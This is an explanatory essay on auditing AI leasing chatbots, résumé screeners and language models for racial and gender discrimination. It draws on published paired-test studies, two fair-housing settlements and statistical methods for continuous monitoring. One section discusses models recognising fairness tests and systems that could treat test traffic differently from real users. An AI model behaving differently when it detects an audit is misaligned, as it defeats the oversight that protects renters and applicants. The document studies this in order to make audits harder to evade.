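A company can turn an audit into advertising. The face recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method borrowed from the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected its photographs of people.

#### How the calculation changes for software

Testing one landlord reveals little about another, but if a thousand landlords use the same screening program with the same settings, one thorough series of tests can show how it treats applicants to all of them. Auditors could plausibly test every widely used program each year. If they detected discrimination 90% of the time and the penalty stayed at $50,000, the developer's expected penalty would be $45,000, 180 times the human landlord's $250.

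That still might not deter the developer. Spread over a thousand landlords, $45,000 is only $45 each. If repairing the program would cost $300,000, paying the penalty every year for five years would be cheaper. Once detection is nearly certain, more testing adds little, and deterrence depends on whether the penalty, or the loss of customers, exceeds the cost of a repair. A penalty that grew with the number of applicants affected would be a stronger deterrent than a fixed one.

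A developer may not know that its program discriminates, whereas a rental agent who lies about a vacancy does so knowingly. In that case, a public audit can lead to a repair simply by revealing the problem. The threat of a penalty would work mainly by giving developers a reason to test their own products before auditors do.

The main danger is that developers will fix only what the auditors tested. Suppose auditors publish results showing that a screening program gives lower scores to applications with typically Black names. The developer could delete names before the program reads the applications, and the program would then pass the same test, but it might still mark applicants down for living in a mostly Black neighbourhood.

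Fixing the software, even thoroughly, can leave the rest of the hiring process unchanged. Vecchione and colleagues warn that a manager can still choose unfairly from a program's fair shortlist, which moves the bias to a stage that is harder to see. They cite a review of more than 100 hiring audits, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

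Auditors can make narrow repairs less attractive by announcing tests without revealing exactly what they will send. Ghent did much the same in its letter, telling agents that more tests were coming but not when or how.

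## What have paired tests of AI systems found so far?

An auditor can run a paired test directly on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or on a product that renters use, such as the chatbot on a landlord's website. Researchers who test a model directly write their own prompts and control all of its input, so they can usually tell what caused a difference in its answers, but no renter has used the system they tested. An auditor who tests the landlord's chatbot learns what answers renters get but often can't tell why, since an answer may come from the model, the landlord's settings or an outdated list of vacancies.

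Almost all the published numbers come from tests of models rather than products, and the results conflict. Some models steered home seekers by race, others showed no measurable difference, and several newer ones favoured Black or female job applicants. Tests of products have led to at least two settlements over housing vouchers, but they have not produced an estimate of how often such products discriminate.

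### Which neighbourhoods do models recommend?

Liu, So and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, sent OpenAI's GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting or buying homes in the ten largest US cities where most residents belong to minorities. The prompts varied the home seeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race, sending minority home seekers towards areas that scored worse on census measures such as income and poverty. When a prompt didn't mention race, the recommendations looked most like those for White people.

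*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to four cities and seven models, each from a different company. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which also brings fair housing cases, so they have some stake in the result. Each prompt told the model to act as a real estate agent and recommend five zip codes to a home buyer. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, White or of unstated race. Some prompts gave no other details about the buyer. Others added what the buyer wanted, such as four bedrooms in a quiet area with good schools, and a final version also asked the model to infer the buyer's priorities. The researchers ran each combination 20 times.

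The table shows the statistically significant correlations for Black buyers. A positive number means that the model recommended zip codes with a larger share of Black residents more often.

| City | Race only | With the buyer's wishes | With wishes and inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Mistral 0.90, GPT-4o 0.60, Claude 0.57 | Gemini 0.58, Claude 0.42 | Gemini 0.59, Claude 0.36 |
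| Chicago | Grok 0.52 | Claude 0.55, GPT-4o 0.46 | Gemini 0.47, Claude 0.45 |
| New York | Llama 0.37 | Mistral 0.39, Claude 0.38 | Claude 0.45 |
| Houston | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.24, Grok −0.41 | none |

An auditor would have found strong steering by Mistral in Los Angeles but none in Houston, so the result of a single-city audit would have depended on the city chosen. Adding the buyer's wishes removed the pattern for some models and produced it for others. Across all three races, Samad and colleagues list 63 significant correlations out of a possible 252, when chance alone would produce about 13. In 50 of these, the model leaned towards areas where the buyer's own group was larger, and in the other 13 it leaned away from them.

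A correlation for one group doesn't by itself show unequal treatment. In Houston, several models sent Hispanic buyers to zip codes with fewer Hispanic residents, but this wouldn't be steering if the models sent everyone else to the same zip codes. The clearest evidence is a direct comparison from Chicago. Among families who wanted good schools, parks and a safe area, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet sent Black families to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many with low opportunity scores, and sent other families mainly to the North Side.

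Real customers seldom tell an estate agent their race, and a prompt that states it may make the model more likely to use it. Developers have also since replaced all seven models.

Newer models did much better in a test that gave them less freedom. For *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) invented 150 renters in New York City. For each renter, the models had to pick the best five apartments from a list of 120, taken from real listings, with rents and commuting times. The request came in four versions: without a name, with a typically White name, with a typically Black name, and with a sentence saying that the renter had a housing voucher. Lo sent 6,840 requests to two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic.

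Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the other, the apartments Claude recommended to voucher holders were $27.60 a month closer in price to the cheapest suitable ones, which helped the renter. Another 105 comparisons, of the neighbourhoods around the recommended apartments, also showed no significant difference. Repeating an identical request changed the answers more than changing the renter's identity did.

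The models treated all renters alike, but their advice was often poor. For 39% of the recommendations, the same list contained an apartment that was cheaper, closer to work and at least as large, and the typical saving was $900 a month. That percentage depends heavily on how many suitable apartments the list contains. A paired test would miss the problem whatever the percentage, because every renter got the same poor advice.

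Lo's results don't necessarily contradict those of Samad and colleagues. Lo used names to signal race, which is a weaker signal than stating the buyer's race, as Samad's team did. Lo's models also had to choose from a fixed list and could compare rents and commutes, whereas Samad's had to rely on their associations with each part of a city. Lo's models were newer, too. A test that stated the renter's race outright but kept the fixed list could separate these explanations.

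The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) also found almost no difference when its lab studied AI-written property descriptions. The lab used 800 listings from zip codes with different racial majorities in four cities, and the descriptions were very positive in tone throughout. Tone is a crude measure, however, because a cheerful description can still hint at who belongs in a neighbourhood.

### Matched résumés

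Early tests mostly found that models favoured White people and men. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about named people in situations such as negotiating over a car. Across 42 prompt templates, the advice was worse for names associated with minorities and women, and worst for names associated with Black women.

Résumé studies from the same year already had less consistent results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review that one team found three résumé-matching models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases, while another found that résumé scores were biased against men. In 2025 researchers had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

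Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one. The model had to say whether the employer should phone each applicant, "yes" or "no". A second set of pairs compared men with women.

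The table gives the gaps in percentage points for some of the models. Positive numbers favour White applicants or men.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

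GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White applicants. Its gap was about as large as that of human employers in a recent American experiment with roughly 83,000 applications. All 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by as much as 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. An employer who relied on that model would still treat applicants differently because of race.

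Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias overcorrected at first and then improved. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison includes only one model from the older generation.

The small net gaps also leave out many disagreements within pairs, because those favouring Black applicants and those favouring White applicants partly cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, favouring the Black applicant in roughly 2,180 and the White applicant in 1,460. The researchers had set the model to give the same answer every time, so something about the names must have changed its decision. That may not have been race, since swapping one White name for another might also change the decision in a borderline case. The study did not compare names of the same race, which would have served the same purpose as HUD's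 trial with two testers of the same race.

Keita and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction when they asked about pay. They turned each of 2,484 public résumés into twelve versions, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent. The study came out in November 2026, but it included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

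### Why the results disagree

Results conflict partly because studies give models different instructions. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave models real mortgage applications with the race and credit score altered. The models recommended denials more often and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. Telling a model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. A company could therefore remove or restore a gap by adding or deleting one sentence in its prompt.

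Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 hiring study in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context to the prompt. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A model may therefore pass a test that uses a bare prompt but behave differently when an employer adds a company description and hiring criteria.

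Studies also differ in how they signal race and sex. Tonneau, Seghal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several cues for the same racial group and found that the gap between groups changed in size and even in direction with the cue. Whether a model treats Black users worse may therefore depend on how they reveal their race.

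The salary study shows how hard it is to signal gender alone. Its male and female résumés differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. An employer might reasonably pay more for some of those qualities. Keita and colleagues therefore reran 300 résumés with identical descriptions. For the ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models, but for the senior expert they did so in only one. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

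In a test of whether four models could identify the racial signals in 504 résumés, the models almost always recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They identified the White versions as White only 8% of the time, mostly answering that they could not tell. This study's comparison of Black and White applicants is therefore closer to a comparison of Black applicants with applicants of unknown race.

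Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. A DeepSeek model favored women for a phone call in Gao and colleagues' test, but a DeepSeek model favored men in the salary study. The two studies may have used different versions, but a single system could easily show both patterns.

Paired tests can give different results for scores and rankings, even for the same decision. If forty applicants score between 80 and 82, someone who loses one point could drop twenty places, but someone ten points ahead of the next applicant would keep the same rank. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, which tested a typical résumé-ranking program with 100 invented candidates and ten versions of each. Changes in scores and in the make-up of the shortlist stayed within the team's limits for every version. Two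 measures of the ranking gave borderline warnings, though one of those warnings was for the neutral version, which carried no signal of identity. Most of the team work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, so this was not an outside audit.

A general finding about ChatGPT or AI hiring is therefore of little use. An auditor needs to know the model version, the full prompt and what the software does with the answer. Outsiders rarely know any of these, so they have to test the product itself.

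### The leasing assistant that refused vouchers

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black renter with a housing voucher, wanted an apartment at Northgate Crossing, a complex in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling. An AI leasing assistant on the manager's website told her the complex would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing group.

Harbor Group managed about 55,000 apartments, and Open Communities spent more than six months finding out whether its other buildings gave the same answer. Open Communities (2024) says it investigated the assistant's statements at over 100 properties. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports over 100 automated replies that turned away people asking about vouchers. The two counts suggest that refusal was nearly universal, but they may describe the same thing, so they don't give a reliable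 rate.

The group and Richardson sued in federal court in September 2023. Illinois bans landlords from rejecting renters because of their source of income, but the federal Act does not, so the plaintiffs argued that the policy had a disparate impact on Black renters. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) says that Black people hold 78% of vouchers in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. In every region where the assistant had turned voucher holders away, Black people's share of vouchers was two to ten times their share of the population.

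This was a test of a deployed system but hardly a paired one. The assistant stated its policy openly, so the group did not need a matched tester without a voucher. A White voucher holder would presumably have got the same refusal, and the evidence about race came from statistics on who holds vouchers. The group described the assistant as "preprogrammed" and alleged that Harbor was using it to announce a blanket ban, so the case did not depend on anything the AI had learned. The software did make the ban more consistent than human agents might have, and its written replies probably made the ban easier to prove.

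The parties settled in January 2024. Harbor agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income, to accept two years of monitoring by Open Communities, and to review its policies and train its staff with the group's help. According to Evanston Now, Harbor had to report voucher applications and denials in eight states. Those reports would let the group see what happened to real applicants after they spoke to the assistant, which no test of the assistant could show.

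The software's developer, PERQ, promised not to supply any client with an assistant that broke the Act by automatically refusing voucher holders. One renter's complaint may therefore have changed the assistant's answers at many buildings that nobody had tested. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, the payment stayed confidential, and no judge ruled on whether the assistant had broken the law.

### A filter in a scheduling program

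Tenant Turner runs a platform on which renters can book their own property tours. The National Fair Housing Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups tested the platform and reviewed its listings, then filed a complaint with the federal government in May 2024. They alleged that landlords could use the software to stop voucher holders from booking a tour themselves.

Here the comparison between renters mattered more. The company replied that voucher holders could still contact the landlord directly, so a single tester might have noticed only an inconvenience. The treatment was unequal because other renters could book at once. Landlords chose the criteria, but the developer had supplied the means to apply them, and two landlords using the same platform could treat the same renter differently.

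The parties announced a settlement on 1 July 2026, more than two years after the complaint. By then Tenant Turner had removed the features that could identify or filter out voucher holders, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026). The company agreed to train its staff, to make new advertisers certify that they follow fair housing law, and to pay the three groups $85,000. It admitted no liability and said it did not believe anyone had used its platform to discriminate.

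The announcement does not give the number of tests or the share of listings that used the filter. It also does not describe the filter as AI, and an ordinary software rule would have been enough to do the filtering. An auditor who tested only language models would not have found this kind of discrimination.

Other groups seem to be testing leasing chatbots too. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that advocacy organizations are looking at how these systems answer questions about vouchers, screening criteria and vacancies, and notes that saved transcripts make the answers easy to compare. The firm is writing to warn landlords and gives no count of violations. The trade publication Multifamily Dive warns of assistants that answer a standard question immediately but leave a disabled renter waiting 48 hours. Two inquiries, one mentioning a wheelchair, would reveal that difference.

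### How common is discrimination by deployed systems?

Studies of models cannot show how common discrimination is in deployed systems, however many prompts they use. A researcher who finds a gap in a model doesn't know how many landlords use that version, what instructions they give it, or whether an employee checks the result. The product cases can't show this either. Richardson's complaint led the group to Harbor, and investigators who follow a complaint should expect to find more discrimination than they would in a random check. Press releases also seldom mention companies that pass a private test.

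The evidence is still at an early stage. In *AI Is Changing Home Buying and Renting* (2025), GAO, Congress's auditor, warns that chatbots and other AI tools may steer renters and buyers towards only some listings or neighbourhoods, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

To measure it, researchers would need a random sample of the systems that applicants meet, and these can be hard to identify. Forney's Findings, a newsletter, describes a leasing chatbot called Ivy Lane, which has an email address at each of the dozens of buildings that Bozzuto, a national landlord, runs around Washington. Bozzuto had never publicly acknowledged that Ivy Lane is a chatbot.

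Researchers could get around this by starting from rental advertisements, as HUD's national studies did, and sending matched inquiries without knowing whether a person or software would reply. They would then record which replies seemed to come from software and give larger buildings more weight. This would work for leasing assistants, but programs that screen applications are harder to sample, because they often act only after someone has paid a fee and supplied a real credit history, and the applicant may never learn which program scored her.

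## How would a deployed model be tested continuously?

Suppose a nonprofit wants to check continuously whether a leasing chatbot that serves several hundred apartment buildings treats Black and White renters alike. Each test would look much like the ones fair housing groups have run for decades, but repeating it creates two new problems. The software may change between tests, and an auditor who tests every week will sooner or later get a result that looks like discrimination but is due to chance.

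### Running the tests

The auditor should first choose one decision to test and the legal standard that applies to it. Here the decision could be whether the chatbot offers a tour of an advertised apartment, and the standard is disparate treatment by race. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this stage to setting the burden of proof in court. The auditor presumes that the system treats people equally and decides in advance how much evidence would overturn that presumption.

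The auditor then needs realistic inquiries, ideally modelled on ones that renters have sent. They should vary in income and household, and some should be borderline, because a renter with an excellent application may get a tour whatever her name is. A language model can write these cheaply. Yashwant and colleagues advise against using the same family of model to write applications and to judge them, since a model may score text in its own style higher. They also include unqualified applicants, so that the test can detect applicants who are wrongly advanced as well as those who are wrongly rejected.

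The auditor makes two versions of each case that differ only in a signal of race, such as the name. The auditor should use a long list of names, because a thousand pairs with the same two names would show only how the chatbot treats those names. Some pairs should be controls, with two names that signal the same race. Before using the names, the auditor should check, outside the product, that people and language models associate them with the intended race.

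Auditors can easily spoil the match between paired requests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. In one subsample, the Black and White names had ended up on different applications, so a new wording of the instructions seemed to open a gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants. When the researchers compared matched applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

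The auditor should send the inquiries through the website that renters use, each in a separate session and in random order. Order matters even more if the software ranks applicants side by side. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference could be due to chance. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

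A chatbot's answers vary, so the auditor should send each version several times over several days. The auditor should then count the pair once, according to which version got more offers, because counting every repeat as a new pair would exaggerate the evidence. The auditor should also save the date, the full text of each exchange and any model version name the service returns.

It also helps to know how large a gap the test could miss. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting artificial disparities in their data. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but their estimate for a planted gap of 0.10 was 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. An auditor who finds no disparity should report how large a gap the test could have missed, so that readers don't take the result as proof that the system is fair.

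If the comparison shows a gap, the auditor should confirm it with new cases and names before accusing anyone. The Equal Rights Center often failed to reproduce a difference when it retested landlords, and some gaps found in software will also disappear on retesting.

### Why one audit goes out of date

New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, and accepts each result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether results last that long. In September 2025, four language models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service.

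Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. When Facchini sent it identical prompts, its overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Several of these gaps changed at least four times as much over the year as they did between two runs five weeks apart, so the changes were probably more than routine variation.

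The evidence for any single change is weaker. Each run had 5,400 requests but only 36 founders' names, and when Facchini treated the names as the unit of evidence, no individual change remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study also had no record of which model version the service had returned in 2025. A log kept at the time would have removed some of that doubt.

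Replacing a model can move a bias to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who still looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

Old audits can still help auditors decide what to look for. The advantage for elite founders appeared in all 16 of Facchini's runs, across models from five companies, but its size varied so much that a figure from one model was a poor estimate for the next. Racial gaps may even change direction between older and newer hiring models, as Gao and colleagues found.

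A deployer can change a product without changing the model. A landlord might edit the chatbot's instructions, connect it to a new list of vacancies or tell it to send some questions to staff. An annual audit could miss all of these changes. Facchini argues for a new audit whenever the model changes, but providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases Facchini could check, they gave less notice than promised. The auditor therefore needs another way to learn about changes.

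### Spotting a change from the outside

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) sets out the basic method, which is to ask a chatbot the same questions at two different times and test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. This works with any chatbot, but detecting a small change takes many questions.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper method for services that give direct access to a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At its lowest randomness setting, it should always pick the token to which it assigns the highest probability. But for some inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie.

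The researchers found these inputs by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping up to five that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 answers to each as a reference. Three new answers per input were then enough for a daily check. If the model gave only one answer for days to an input where it used to alternate, something had probably changed.

The team monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed that the provider had begun redirecting requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents a year per service.

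An earlier method uses log probabilities, which some services return to show how likely the model was to produce each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used this method to check 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate in the 2026 study works out to about 2.4 a year.

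These rates suggest that an annual audit will often span at least one change, but they may not apply to the largest developers. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose files anyone can download, mostly run by smaller hosting companies. The researchers found none in OpenAI's 19 services. They also couldn't tell what had changed. Two hosting companies they asked declined to give details, and two other providers didn't reply.

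Neither of the cheap methods would work on a typical leasing chatbot, because a renter can't adjust its randomness or see its log probabilities. The auditor would have to use the basic method, perhaps by asking the same fifty harmless questions about parking, pets and lease lengths every week. This would detect a new model or rewritten instructions more easily than a subtle adjustment. A change in the answers is a good reason to run a larger batch of paired tests immediately, though it doesn't show that the chatbot has become less fair. The auditor should also keep running some paired tests when the answers seem unchanged, because the weekly questions will miss some changes.

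### Why weekly checks produce false alarms

Auditors usually report a difference when chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the chatbot is fair and the auditor tests a fresh batch of pairs every week, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Testing all the pairs collected so far each week, instead of only the new ones, lowers the chance of a false alarm within the year, but it is still about a third. McNemar's test, like most standard tests, assumes that the auditor chooses the number of pairs beforehand and tests once. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result creates many chances for a false alarm.

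The auditor could demand stronger evidence each week to compensate for checking repeatedly. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (*Auditing Fairness by Betting*, 2023) tried a correction of this kind on credit, census and insurance data and found it slow to detect unfair models. They recommend an anytime-valid test instead, which keeps its stated false-alarm rate however often the auditor checks the results.

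### Betting against the chatbot

In this kind of test, the auditor places imaginary bets that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1 and ignores pairs that the chatbot treats alike. After each discordant pair, she multiplies her wealth by 1.3 if the chatbot favoured group A, and by 0.7 if it favoured group B. If the chatbot favours A, then A, then B in the first three discordant pairs, her wealth goes to 1.3, then 1.69, then about 1.18.

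If the chatbot is fair, each discordant pair is equally likely to multiply the auditor's wealth by 1.3 or by 0.7. The average of 1.3 and 0.7 is 1, so on average she neither gains nor loses. She raises the alarm if her wealth ever reaches 20.

The false-alarm rate is then at most 5%. Imagine many auditors who all bet against fair chatbots and stop when their wealth reaches 20. Their average wealth must stay at 1, because the bets are fair, and nobody's wealth can fall below zero. So no more than one in twenty of them can reach 20, because otherwise the average would be above 1. This is true no matter how long they bet or how often they check their results.

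Now suppose the chatbot favours group A in 65% of discordant pairs. Her wealth grows by multiplication, so its speed depends on logarithms:

0.65 × ln 1.3 + 0.35 × ln 0.7 ≈ 0.0457 per discordant pair

ln 20 / 0.0457 ≈ 66 discordant pairs

If one pair in ten is discordant and the net measure is 3 percentage points, an auditor would typically need about 660 pairs, about 66 of them discordant. At 100 pairs a week, that would take about seven weeks. The number needed varies a lot by chance, and most runs would take between about 20 and 130 discordant pairs.

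An auditor who can check the results at any time needs stronger evidence than one who tests only once. In the earlier example of 200 pairs, 30 favoured the White tester and 14 the Black tester, which was significant in a one-time test. Betting on the same 44 pairs would leave the auditor with about 17.8, so she would have to keep testing unless her wealth had reached 20 earlier.

Fixed stakes of 1.3 and 0.7 also miss small gaps. If the chatbot favours group A in fewer than about 58% of discordant pairs, the auditor's wealth tends to shrink. Stakes of 1.1 and 0.9 would detect a 55% lean, but only after about 600 discordant pairs. Chugg and colleagues avoid guessing the right stake by adjusting it as results come in. This is allowed as long as the auditor fixes each stake before seeing the result it applies to.

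A very large test could flag a gap too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues show how to set up their betting-based test to detect only gaps above a chosen size, such as one percentage point. When choosing the legal standard, the auditor should determine whether the law tolerates even a small gap.

#### Betting in both directions

The auditor may not know which group the chatbot favours. She can split her starting wealth into two accounts of 0.5, betting one on group A and the other on group B, and raise the alarm when either reaches 20. Each account must then grow fortyfold, which takes about 81 discordant pairs instead of 66 if 65% of them favour the same group. This modest increase lets her detect discrimination against White renters as well as Black ones.

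#### Starting again after a change

When the chatbot changes, the auditor should open a new account with a wealth of 1. These bets tend to lose money against a fair system, so if the old version was fair, the old account would typically hold about 0.01 after 100 discordant pairs. If the new version then favoured group A 65% of the time, the old account would need about 169 more discordant pairs to reach 20, while a new account would need about 66.

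She can't restart merely because she is losing, since that would bring back the problem of repeated chances. The reason has to come from outside the bets, such as a notice from the developer or a change in the answers to the harmless questions. Even legitimate restarts raise the overall chance of a false alarm. If the chance is 5% for each version, ten fair versions would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. To keep the overall chance below 5%, she can raise the alarm level to 40 for the first version, 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on.

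### Many groups and many tasks

An auditor may want to follow six groups across five kinds of decision, which makes 30 comparisons. The simplest way to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% is to raise the alarm level from 20 to 600. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching 600 takes about 140 discordant pairs in the affected comparison, only about twice as many as reaching 20.

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, look for faster ways to combine the accounts. Multiplying them works very well if the system discriminates in most of the comparisons, because many weak signals reinforce each other, but it works badly if only a few are affected. In a simulation with 250 streams of data, almost all of them fair, this method still hadn't detected the unfairness after 1,000 rounds. Averaging the accounts works much better in that situation.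 Since the auditor doesn't know how many comparisons are affected, they suggest putting half the money on each method, which does nearly as well as the better of the two.

Averaging is safer than multiplying for paired tests, because multiplying requires the comparisons to be independent. They are not independent if the auditor compares Black, Hispanic and Asian renters with the same White renter. A combined alarm does not show which group or decision is affected, so the auditor still has to find that out.

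### When the only way in is a job application

Renters can question a leasing chatbot for free, but many hiring programs only evaluate people who apply for a real vacancy. Sending 660 pairs to one employer would mean 1,320 fake applications. Recruiters would waste time on them, and a fictitious candidate who made the shortlist could take a real person's place.

The auditor could instead send one pair of applications to each of several hundred employers that use the same program and withdraw any application that succeeds. This spreads the burden, but because employers use different settings, the result would describe the program's typical use and not any particular employer's. Whether the auditor may lawfully apply under invented names is a separate question.

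A better arrangement would be to give auditors a test copy of the program with an employer's actual settings, so they could run thousands of applications through it without bothering anyone. The employer or developer would have to provide the copy, and would then know about the test. Auditors could send a small number of covert applications to the deployed program to check that the copy behaves the same way.

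### When a system treats tests differently

A system may behave differently during a test even if nobody intends it to. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each had been for. The models described a request as a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time when it had listed identical applications under different names, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. The models ranked the identical applications as ties, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

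A company could also deliberately treat test traffic differently. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) mention this possibility for services under outside monitoring, though they think getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than undisclosed updates would. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends sending prompts that look like ordinary traffic. This is an old idea in fair housing, where a test is useless if the agent recognizes the tester. A paired test of a chatbot is somewhat hard to detect, because each conversation involves only one renter and looks suspicious only when compared with the other conversation in the pair.

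Covert tests work best alongside records of real applicants, like the reports Harbor had to make under its settlement with Open Communities. If invented Black and White renters got tours equally often, but real Black renters got them far less often than real White renters, the auditor would have a reason to investigate. The cause might be special treatment of tests, a decision by staff after the chat, or a difference in the renters' finances.

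Real records may include too few people from some groups. An auditor can invent as many inquiries from older Black women as she likes, but a landlord's files may contain only a few dozen. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that common fairness measures often flag differences in such small groups that are only noise, and proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

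### What matched pairs cannot show

Pairs that differ only in race can't reveal disparate impact, such as the impact of a screening score based on credit history. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes paired studies as tests of "blindness", which check whether a decision-maker uses race directly, and warns that passing a fairness test does not certify that a system is fair.

To measure disparate impact, the auditor has to compare groups with their actual differences in income and credit history. She could use the landlord's records, or run a realistic sample of applications through the program and compare what share of each group it accepts. She can do the second without seeing how the program works inside, but she needs good data about the people who apply.

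Proving the disparity is only the first of three steps in a case under American employment law, which Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*. The plaintiff shows that a practice harms one group disproportionately. The employer then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff has to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need about as well. Taken literally, the last step could require a rejected applicant to build an alternative to the employer's AI model.

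Cen and colleagues propose a way to show, with fewer resources, that a better model could exist. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, measures the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in each, and uses a formula to predict that trade-off for a model as large as the employer's. She needs test data, a small sample of the employer's training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. So far the researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data, with one measure of fairness and one of accuracy. It is not ready to be used to decide a lawsuit, but it shows that an auditor might need access to much less than the complete model.

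### How much access is enough?

Companies often resist giving auditors access, saying it would expose trade secrets or personal data. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, which avoids most of that problem because auditors see only the answers to their own questions. It is also relatively cheap, and the same test still works after the developer replaces the model. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access doesn't show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

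Black-box access is usually enough to test a public chatbot for disparate treatment. If changing only the name reliably changes whether the chatbot offers a tour, the auditor can show unequal treatment without seeing the model's code, and she can check a promised repair by running the test again. She does need to be sure that software gave the answers, because on some websites an employee may take over the conversation.

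The auditor needs more access when applicants can't see the important decision. If a program scores them, they may see only a rejection weeks later, after a manager has also had a say. She would learn far more from a test copy that displays the scores, and she could use the records of real decisions to check whether managers follow them. To find out why a system discriminates, she may also need its instructions and settings. Those will often be more useful than the underlying model, as in the Harbor and Tenant Turner cases, where the alleged discrimination came from a policy or a filter that somebody had chosen.

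## Is it lawful to pose as a customer of a landlord or of an AI system?

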